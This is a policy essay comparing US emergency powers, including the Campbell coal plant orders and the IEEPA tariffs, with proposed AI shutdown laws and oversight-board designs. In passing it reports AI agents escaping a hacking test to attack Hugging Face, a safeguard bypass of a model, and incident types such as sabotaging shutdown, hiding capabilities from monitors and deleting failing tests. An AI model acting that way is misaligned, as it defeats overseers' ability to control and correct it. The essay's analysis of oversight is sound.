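Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the energy secretary order whatever temporary connections, generation, delivery or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet an emergency. He can use this power in wartime, or when he determines that an emergency exists from a sudden rise in demand, from a shortage of electricity, power plants, power lines, or fuel or water for the plants, or from "other causes". National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains that he doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing. A company that obeys is protected from liability even if a court later sets the order aside. That protection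 would be worth copying in an AI statute, since it gives a company's lawyers less reason to argue before complying.

The 90-day limit, which Congress added in 2015, applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental rules, and the secretary can renew those orders as often as he considers necessary. Other orders have no fixed limit.

Congress first gave this emergency power to the Federal Power Commission, a multi-member board. When Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, it moved the power to the secretary and most ordinary regulation to a new board, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). American electricity law therefore already has the arrangement that supporters of fast executive action want for AI, in which a board regulates in normal times and a cabinet secretary can act in an emergency without asking the board.

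For almost half a century, energy secretaries used their emergency power sparingly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 16 events that led to emergency orders from 2000 to 2024, mostly storms, heat waves and equipment shortages. It lists 23 such events from January 2025 to October 1, 2026.

The increase alone is not evidence of abuse. In most of the recent events, as in the older ones, grid operators asked for help during a heat wave or winter storm and the department agreed, often within a day. These cases support the argument for fast executive action. In seven of the 23 events, however, Wright stopped a power plant from retiring, apparently without a request from the grid operator.

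### Seven orders for the Campbell plant

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, announced in 2021 that it would close its J.H. Campbell plant 15 years early. It bought a gas plant to replace most of Campbell's 1,420 megawatts and expected the closure to help save its customers $600 million by 2040, according to Canary Media. The state's utility regulator approved the plan in 2022, as did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states and Manitoba. The plant was due to close on May 31, 2025, and Wright issued his first order eight days before that.

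| Issued | In force until | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | August 21, 2025 | Possible shortfalls in summer |
| August 20, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | Shortage of electricity and power plants |
| November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | Plant closures and cold weather |
| February 17, 2026 | May 18, 2026 | Shortfalls at times of high demand, especially in winter |
| May 18, 2026 | August 16, 2026 | Tight reserves all year |
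| August 14, 2026 | November 14, 2026 | Closures, data centers and a January storm |
| November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 | A new report on the winter's cold weather |

The grounds for the emergency orders changed from summer heat to winter cold and then to year-round conditions. When the current order expires, the emergency will have lasted 630 days.

Michigan disputed the claimed emergency from the start. By August 2025, the state's regulator was saying that every electricity provider in Michigan had shown it had enough capacity for the next four years, according to WVPE's *Environmental groups protest DOE decision to force aging coal burning power plant* (2025). MISO, the regional grid operator, was more guarded. FOX 17's *Energy Secretary extends order to keep Ottawa County coal power plant running* reports that before the first summer, MISO expected enough electricity to meet peak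 demand but warned of "elevated risk" in extreme weather. After the third order, MISO said only that it would work with the utility to comply.

Consumers Energy reported that the Campbell coal plant had a net cost of $259 million through June 30, 2026, after $239 million of revenue from MISO, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). That is about $640,000 a day. By November the company had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

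Customers pay most of this. FERC let Consumers Energy spread the cost across MISO's northern and central regions, so households in North Dakota help pay for a Michigan coal plant that Michigan had decided to close. The company joined the lawsuit over the first order only to protect its right to recover these costs. A company that can pass on the cost of an order has little reason to fight it. An AI developer whose model is offline has no customers to bill, so it would probably fight an order much harder.

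### The reliability case

Wright's worry about supply has some basis. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the sixth in the series, gives the government's fullest argument, and much of its evidence comes from organizations with no stake in coal. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, warned in May 2025 that MISO's region was at elevated risk of running short of reserves when demand was high or output low. In January 2026 it rated the region at high risk over the next five years, because new plants were not keeping up with retirements and with demand from data centers. A MISO executive had given Congress a similar warning in March 2025.

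On January 24, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, MISO declared an emergency alert in its northern and central regions because of plant breakdowns, high demand and limits on moving power between areas. The Campbell plant produced more than 650 megawatts every day of the storm, according to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order to Address Critical Grid Reliability*.

Wright's best argument is that closing a coal plant is hard to undo, so if he waited until a shortage was certain, the plant would be gone. The workers leave, the permits and contracts lapse, and the owner starts to dismantle it. New gas turbines can take up to seven years to arrive.

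A rough calculation shows why somebody might accept the cost. At $640,000 a day, a 90-day order costs about $58 million. If a serious regional blackout would cost $5 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the order is worth issuing when it lowers the chance of that blackout over the 90 days by at least about 1.2 percentage points. Keeping a large plant open might plausibly lower the risk that much in a bad winter, but this is much harder to believe for a mild October.

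The sixth order also contains some evidence against itself. NERC had put the region at normal risk for 2026 in its latest winter assessment, and MISO's spring auction found that the capacity on offer was growing faster than demand. From January to May 2026 the plant ran at an average of about 28 percent of its maximum output. (This last figure proves little, since a reserve plant can earn its keep in a few bad hours.)

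Wright has claimed that the orders keeping Campbell and other coal plants open probably saved hundreds of lives. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever been needed to prevent an outage, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. Either side could be right. The August order cites the January alert but does not estimate what would have happened that day without Campbell.

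### The court's answer

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order. At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyers argued that the administration did not have to wait for a blackout and that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed. One of the judges asked whether climate change would count, according to Inside Climate News. If the secretary's opinion is enough, a later secretary could use the same power to keep solar farms open or to override a state's approval of a new gas plant.

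On September 11, three D.C. Circuit judges ruled unanimously against the Department of Energy. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) holds that the emergency power applies only where an electricity shortage threatens substantial harm and the department, rather than a state, must act at once. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close. The energy secretary may step in only when states and their utilities can't or won't act in time.

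The department had offered two justifications, and the court rejected both. The department first cited a possible shortfall in the summer of 2025, but the NERC report it quoted had found adequate resources for normal peaks, and the department admitted that MISO had bought enough capacity. The judges would not accept "the mere possibility" of a shortfall without details of how severe or likely it was, or when and where it would occur. The department also argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, which the court treated as a matter for ordinary planning.

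A danger can be years away and still meet the test, National Law Review explains, if only immediate action will avert it. In the court's example, a deteriorating nuclear plant will probably cause a serious outage in three years unless somebody acts now, and the state will not act. An emergency trigger for AI could work the same way, covering a stolen model that nobody has used yet as well as one already attacking a hospital.

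The ruling had no immediate effect on the plant. It came almost 16 months after the first order was issued and more than a year after that order expired, when the sixth order was in force. Opponents have to challenge each renewal separately, starting with a request that the department reconsider, and the department can issue orders faster than a court can hear the challenges.

CBS News described the seventh order as defiance of the court, although the court had vacated only the first order, and Wright now had evidence from a winter that came after he signed that one. But he was still relying on a reading of the law that the judges had rejected. On October 26 the department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from West Virginia and 12 other states. Michigan and the environmental groups opposed the request on November 18, according to *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject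 DOE Coal Plan Rehearing* (Mehta, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of a decision. If the ruling stands, more than 40 similar orders and extensions could be open to challenge, according to *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (Benesch, 2026).

### A lasting danger or a pretext?

Wright may both believe that the Midwest is running short of power and want to save the coal industry, which the administration says it is trying to do. What evidence could an outsider use to judge which motive explains the orders?

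The length of an emergency is a poor guide to whether it is a pretext. The longest earlier case since 2000, which concerned two coal-fired units in Virginia, also lasted 630 days, from June 2017 to March 2019. But somebody had asked for those orders, and they were to last until workers finished a transmission line, which anyone could check. The August order for Campbell says that the emergency will continue in the near term and probably "in subsequent years", and it names no level of reserves or new supply that would end it. If the department published such a level and closed the plant when the region reached it, the suspicion of pretext would be much weaker.

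MISO's hourly records of spare capacity during Winter Storm Fern would also help show whether the Campbell plant was needed. It was needed if MISO would have had to cut off customers without the plant's 650 megawatts. If MISO had several times that amount in reserve, someone should explain why the plant is still worth $640,000 a day.

It also matters whether the government is trying to relieve the shortage by other means. In July 2025, between the first and second orders, the same department canceled a $4.9 billion conditional loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a transmission line planned to carry wind power from Kansas to the Midwest. The department could reply that private investors should pay for the line, and that wind doesn't help on a calm, freezing night. But an official who really expects blackouts usually wants every available source of power.

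Some evidence counts against the coal explanation. One of the seven plants, Eddystone in Pennsylvania, burns oil and gas. PJM, the grid operator there, publicly supported the order, although it had approved the plant's retirement and had not requested the delay.

The danger seems real but slow, and calling it an emergency is the pretext. The administration disagreed with Michigan about how to plan for the next five years, and section 202(c) let it get its way without going through the state's process. This is less sinister than inventing a shortage, but it may be the more common kind of abuse, because the official can defend every renewal with a true statement about risk. An AI department could do the same for years, since developers of AI models will probably always have dangerous capabilities to worry about.

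Two bills in Congress would narrow the power. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act would let the secretary delay a retirement only when the grid operator requests it and nothing else will meet the emergency. The Energy Bills Relief Act would limit emergencies to those that exist or will occur within six months, and would make every order expire after 90 days. All seven Michigan orders already had expiry dates, so an expiry requirement alone would have made no difference there.

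### National emergencies that nobody ends

Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Wright cites the declaration in his orders, though section 202(c) does not require one. The energy emergency is one of roughly 50 national emergencies in force under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. About half are more than ten years old, and the oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis.

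A declaration under the Act gives a president access to more than 130 powers, all in other statutes, and he has to say which ones he is using. Most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and few Americans notice them. Few people would call a 47-year-old dispute with Iran an emergency in the ordinary sense, though many of the sanctions are probably good policy.

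Some emergencies exist because Congress failed to legislate. In August 2001, the law behind export controls was about to lapse, so President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. They rested on that emergency for 17 years, until Congress passed the statute that Commerce later used against Anthropic. Bush's decision is hard to fault, because without it the United States would have had little control over exports of sensitive technology. But it also gave Congress less reason to hurry.

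Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent permanent emergencies. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a short notice. Each house must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. Originally the two houses could end an emergency by majority vote without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't change people's legal rights in this way. Since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto.

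In practice, ending an emergency that the president wants to keep takes two thirds of both houses. Ackerman's design instead requires larger and larger majorities to continue one. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. The main success came in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later.

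Party loyalty often stops a resolution to end an emergency before it reaches the president. In February 2025 the Senate rejected one on the energy emergency, 47 to 52. The following month, House leaders avoided a vote on the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs with a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day toward the law's deadline for a vote.

### The emergency tariffs

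Presidents invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more often than any other emergency statute. Once a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he can block or regulate many kinds of foreign transactions. Trump became the first president to use the act to impose tariffs in February 2025, when he put them on Chinese goods over the fentanyl trade. In April he extended them to nearly every country, citing the trade deficit, which the United States has run every year since the 1970s.

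On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. By then the tariffs had been in effect for just over a year, and importers had paid well over $130 billion. The Court left the question of refunds to other courts.

A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, less than four months after they began, but higher courts let the government keep collecting them during the appeals. Judges are understandably reluctant to block a president's policy before the last appeal is decided, so even an unlawful emergency measure can run for a year.

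The Supreme Court decided only that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. It did not decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted half a century was an emergency. Courts usually find it easier to say what an emergency power allows than to tell a president that his emergency doesn't exist. The Campbell ruling is unusual because the judges did examine the emergency. They could do so because section 202(c) describes the kinds of shortage that count, while "unusual and extraordinary threat" is a much less specific standard.

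Trump announced a replacement tariff the same day under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps the tariff at 15 percent and ends it after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend it. Had he been limited to this law in 2025, he could still have acted at once, but he would have needed a vote in Congress by the summer to keep the tariff.

### Limits on governors after COVID-19

State courts and voters have gone further than Congress. A 1976 Michigan law let the governor declare an emergency for 28 days but required the legislature's approval to extend it. In 2020 the legislature extended Governor Gretchen Whitmer's COVID-19 emergency to April 30, then refused to extend it again. She ended the emergency that day and immediately declared a new one on the same facts.

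In October the Michigan Supreme Court ruled unanimously that her authority under the 1976 law had run out on April 30. Four of the seven justices also struck down a 1945 law that let a governor act for as long as she thought the emergency lasted. They held that it handed over too much legislative power with too few limits.

Whitmer's maneuver was very close to what Wright has done with the Campbell plant, and the danger she faced was more obvious, but the statutes differ. Requiring ratification makes the work easier for judges as well as for legislators. Michigan's law said who had to approve a longer emergency, so the justices only had to check whether the legislature had done so, whereas the D.C. Circuit had to study auction results and reserve forecasts.

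The ruling still took five months. Within days, Michigan's health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a public health law, much as Trump found another tariff statute. This was probably fortunate, since cases were rising, but it shows that limiting one power may achieve little if an official has another.

In May 2021, about 52 percent of Pennsylvania voters approved two constitutional amendments limiting the governor's emergency powers. Previously, the governor could declare a disaster for 90 days and renew the declaration indefinitely. The state's supreme court held in July 2020 that the legislature could not end a declaration without giving the governor a chance to veto the decision. A declaration now lasts 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end it early by a simple majority, which the governor cannot veto.

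The new rule soon ended an emergency unrelated to the pandemic. Governor Tom Wolf had first declared a disaster over opioid overdoses in January 2018 and had renewed it every 90 days since. The legislature let it lapse in August 2021, although people were still dying of overdoses in large numbers. Defenders of executive power can fairly cite this as a drawback of the rule. The legislature could have passed ordinary laws to continue the useful parts, but legislatures sometimes don't act when nothing requires them to.

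### Which emergency statutes could reach an AI developer

No general emergency statute mentions frontier models. The export-control order against Anthropic is the only publicly known case of the federal government using an existing power to force a model offline, and lawyers still dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The other powers it might use are less suited to this purpose.

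In May 2026 the Department of Energy used Section 202(c) to let PJM call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). A secretary would probably have difficulty using the same section to cut off electricity to a dangerous model. Under the Campbell ruling, the emergency has to be a shortage of electricity, and an AI agent that steals passwords doesn't cause one. The Congressional Research Service does describe the power as covering almost any change to how the system operates, which might include deliveries to a particular customer. But even if an order cut off those deliveries, the data center could start its own generators.

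The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, demand information, and make companies prioritize defense contracts. Biden used the information power in a 2023 order to make developers report on their largest models, and Trump canceled the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions. On a broad reading, the president could "allocate" a data center's computers away from a dangerous model. On a narrower reading, Congress wrote the law to get things made for national defense, and an order to stop making something is not an allocation. Critics of Biden's reporting rule similarly complained that he had turned a law about military supplies into general supervision of AI.

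IEEPA is easier to apply to a foreign model than to an American one. If a Chinese company's agents attacked American hospitals, the president could block the company's payments and its contracts with American cloud providers. If an American model went wrong in the United States, he would need to show a threat from abroad and a foreign interest in the property. Some lawyers read "any interest" broadly enough to cover a foreign investor's stake in the developer. Others would answer that this reading makes the limit meaningless, and the tariff ruling suggests that the Supreme Court is unwilling to stretch the statute. IEEPA also protects personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on those exceptions to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a chatbot's answers seem at least as informational as videos.

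Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. In 2010 critics accused Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins of proposing an internet kill switch in a cybersecurity bill. The senators replied that section 706 already gave the president much broader power, and that their bill would narrow it. Some lawyers doubt that a law written for telephones and telegraphs covers the internet, let alone a data center computer connected to it. No president has tried to use section 706 on either.

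## An AI shutdown power held by a department or by a board

No existing emergency statute fits an AI model well, so a reliable shutdown power would need a new law. The two main bills in Congress would both give the power to a cabinet secretary. Proposals to give it to an oversight board have so far come from researchers and think tanks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If it doesn't, a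 member will have to reintroduce the bill in the new House, where Democrats will have the majority.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that trains an enormous model but sells nothing is not covered, however dangerous the model is. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions by rule every year, so the official with the emergency power would also help decide which companies it applies to.

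Covered companies would have to keep a working ability to stop the model, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of these counts:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
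- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's loss-of-control scenario is much broader than the usual meaning of the term, because it applies even when the operator could stop the system immediately. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. A secretary looking for a pretext could probably find a covered incident at any large developer in any month.

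In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. A secretary who learned that a model was about to attack a hospital would have to determine that its preparations already counted as an incident before ordering a shutdown.

Once the secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, he may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. He must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but he doesn't need their agreement. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

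A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary who signed the order to reconsider it, and the order stays in force while he decides. If he doesn't answer within five days, his silence counts as a refusal, so a company that files at the last minute could wait until the seventh day and never receive a reason. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and the same court ruled on the Campbell plant long after the first order for that plant had expired.

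The order has no expiry date. The secretary must report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, and Congress doesn't have to approve the order.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The fine would require a hearing first, but the order would not. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

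An exemption for "technical defects" could undermine the shutdown power. A violation caused by such a defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but it might also excuse a developer whose off switch fails for most of a month after a shutdown order.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that no law requires developers to keep a way to stop it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June. The complaint is fair, and the bill would replace Commerce's improvised letter with a stated trigger, a range of milder measures and a clear route to court, which export-control law mostly blocks.

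In August, Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization and that Congress should therefore act this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Supporters also think an off switch would be good for business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. He argues that customers will trust agents with more important work if the developer can stop them. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is strong support for making companies build the switch, but it doesn't show whom voters would trust to use it.

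Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power in time. He says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are far more likely to misuse it or create new problems, and that companies might do only what the federal standard requires instead of competing on safety.

His doubt about timing is well founded, given how long it took to identify OpenAI's agents. But the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help even if the secretary never issued an order. OpenAI needed days to shut down every version of its internal model, which suggests that some developers lack a good off switch. A minimum standard could make some companies complacent, but having no standard seems unlikely to make them more careful.

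Reason also reports concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. The sponsors used the breach to promote the bill but had apparently already drafted it.

### Whether the bill would have covered the breach

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's hacking tests, so Broadband Breakfast doubts that the bill would have covered it.

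The government's lawyers could reasonably argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and that the agents were still trying to pass the test when they broke into the servers. Nobody should have to settle this question during an attack. The sponsors could avoid it by excluding a test only while the system remains inside the test environment.

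Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, which is probably a smaller obstacle. The bill covers only companies that offer a large AI system to others, but it defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power. OpenAI would qualify because of its public models, and a secretary could then argue that his power extended to the unreleased one.

The bill is also a poor fit for the Anthropic case, although Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind both episodes. Nobody had reported deaths or damage from the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and a model that obeys a user who has tricked it isn't obviously pursuing a goal of its own. The secretary of homeland security would therefore have had trouble finding a covered incident. Commerce could still have sent its letter, because the bill doesn't change export controls.

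### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing certain crimes or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The secretary doesn't have to wait for harm to occur, and the definition has no general exception for tests.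 He might have been able to apply it to the agents inside Hugging Face if he could show they were capable of causing $1 billion in damage.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes far better safeguards than those in the AI Kill Switch Act:

- A provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order after 90.
- The secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding.
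- Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it when the company meets them or the risk has passed.
- The company can get an expedited hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.

The conditions for lifting an order would have answered one of the questions that four House members put to Commerce in June. They would also make it harder to keep changing the requirements for ending an order, as the energy secretary did with the Campbell plant. But the same secretary kept Campbell open through seven orders by making fresh findings. A provisional order followed by a final one could also keep a model offline for 135 days before any renewal was required.

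Some of the information would come from private auditors licensed by Commerce, who must refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain an auditor. The 72-hour limit is also much longer than the 13 hours in which one attack gained high-level access.

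In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, Trahan released an outline of a version that would preserve stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for it.

### Proposals for a board

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a board with power to stop AI development. The proposal is for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all intellectual work, and runs it as a single project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval before training a larger model or using one for certain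 kinds of research.

An emergency pause would start at the bottom:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can have a training run halted. One senior colleague on duty carries out the instruction. This person has no contact with the model, so that it can't talk him out of it.
2. Within about an hour, the employee justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams.
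3. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the board and a senior executive official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Restarting takes a supermajority and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for example if a foreign government threatened to attack the project. So the proposal lets almost anybody stop the work, but only the board can restart it. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line.

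This default, like the rule that a frozen test stays frozen, suits work inside the project but not a public model, because a mistaken employee could keep the model offline until a supermajority agreed to reconnect it. Even inside the project, someone might use the rule for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, or letting staff only request a pause, which would protect better against sabotage but slow the response to a dangerous model.

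Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, start from China's emergency law, which divides a response into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. They want regulators to require developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to a measure for each, including suspending access to a critically dangerous model. They also recommend regular drills and suggest that a company in trouble could call on pre-vetted outside experts.

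These measures apply mainly to developers, and the proposal does not include a board. But it contains good evidence that promises are not enough. Eight of the 20 companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 never published the safety frameworks they had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to enforce a threshold.

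In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on the emergency powers that state governors might use against AI. An emergency declaration would require an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. It would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, perhaps 14 days, and every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would also list the permitted tools and exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

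Cato answers the objection about speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours. This is true of ratification and expiry, but it's doubtful for the independent finding if the governor needs one before acting. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach came out more than a month after the tests stopped, so an independent finding would work better as a condition for extending an order than for issuing one. Fourteen days is also longer than necessary if a small board ratifies the order instead of a legislature.

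### A board with three time limits

Here is one way to combine these ideas. It is an illustration, and the periods are a matter of judgment.

- One member of a five-member board is always on duty and may order a hold of up to 24 hours, after a board engineer has checked the evidence and the wording of the order.
- Three of the five members may extend the hold to seven days from its start. They can vote by telephone.
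- After hearing the company and obtaining an independent technical finding, the full board may extend the hold to 30 days by a vote with published reasons.

The hold lapses after 30 days unless the board has imposed a lasting restriction through its ordinary procedure. Every extension needs three votes, no matter how many seats are vacant. A hold requires a loss of control, or specific evidence that a model is about to cause serious harm. An incident during a test qualifies as soon as the system reaches a computer outside the test environment. The board must state what would end the hold, as the commerce secretary must under the FRONTIER Act.

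### The June order under each arrangement

Suppose that each decision-maker had stopped Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, when Commerce's letter arrived, and that the facts met every trigger.

| Arrangement | When the order first lapses without a new decision | Who can keep it in force |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's actual letter | Never | No decision needed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Never | No decision needed |
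| FRONTIER Act | July 27 | The commerce secretary |
| Board with three time limits | June 13 | Three of five members |

The board could have kept Fable 5 offline until July 12, longer than Commerce did, but three people would have had to look at the evidence by Saturday evening. They could have tried the same hacking tasks on a rival model, as Anthropic says it did on Friday night. If they had got the same result as Anthropic, they might have let the hold lapse after one day instead of 19. At the $2 million an hour assumed earlier for a wrongful shutdown, the hold would then have cost $48 million instead of about $900 million.

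They might also have decided that a partial bypass of a very capable model was too alarming to ignore. In that case the company would have had a hearing and written reasons by June 19. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary's failure to respond could have counted as a refusal on that same day.

### The July breach under each arrangement

A board would not have ended the attack on Hugging Face any sooner, because nobody knew until July 20 whom to order to stop it. The duty member could then have made OpenAI shut down its internal model, and three votes would have extended the hold to July 27. OpenAI took until July 29 to shut the model down, so the board's order might have sped this up. The secretary of homeland security could have given the same order under the AI Kill Switch Act, unless the bill's exclusion for tests prevented it. The bill's 15-day reporting limit would have given OpenAI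 until August 4 to tell him.

Under a 48-hour reporting rule, the duty member could have learned of the July 5 server takeover just before OpenAI restarted the tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied, because the takeover happened in a test and on OpenAI's own equipment.

A 24-hour hold would probably only have delayed the attack, perhaps from July 11 to July 12, because the agents first took data from Hugging Face about 80 hours after the tests resumed. To do more than delay it, three members would have had to extend the hold to July 14 and use the week to find out how the agents were reaching the internet. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed rule, which keeps a halted run halted until the board approves a restart, would have been better here.

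Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

### Members whom the president can fire

After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss any member of this board, but dismissals would not help him keep a model offline, because every extension needs three votes.

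A president who wants to keep a dangerous model running can do so more easily. If he fires three members, the board can't extend a hold, and if he fires all five, it can't order one. The board's defenders can reply that a secretary is no better, because the president can tell him not to act. Automatic holds would still give some protection. So would a rule letting the board's senior engineer order the first 24 hours of a hold when no member is in office, though the president might fire her too.

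### Secret intelligence and enforcement

The executive may know things that a board doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service has stolen a model, or might itself be using the model that the board's duty member is about to switch off.

Secrecy alone is not a good reason to exclude a board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as an example, has up to five civilian members and oversees the government's nuclear weapons facilities. Members of an AI board could likewise hold security clearances. Getting the information to them quickly is harder, but the government has solved a similar problem. In 1959 it set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The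 board's duty member could be on the distribution list. The president could also have the right to exempt a specific military or intelligence use from the first 24 hours of a hold.

Enforcement is a more serious objection. Congress could give a board the same power to issue subpoenas and fines that the AI Kill Switch Act gives the department. But if a developer refused to comply, officers might have to enter a data center, and the board would have no police. It would depend on the attorney general to go to court and on federal officers to carry out the judge's order. An administration that disagreed with the board could delay both. The board would be even weaker against a model running abroad, because stopping it might take diplomacy, sanctions or a military operation. The executive is clearly the better choice for dealing with a hostile foreign model.

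### Caution and capture

A board may hesitate when it should act, as the Fed's supervisors did before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Letting the member on duty order the first hold avoids the search for consensus, but that member may still be reluctant to take a popular product offline. The statute could require her to record a decision on every serious alarm, with reasons, so that decisions not to act can also be reviewed later.

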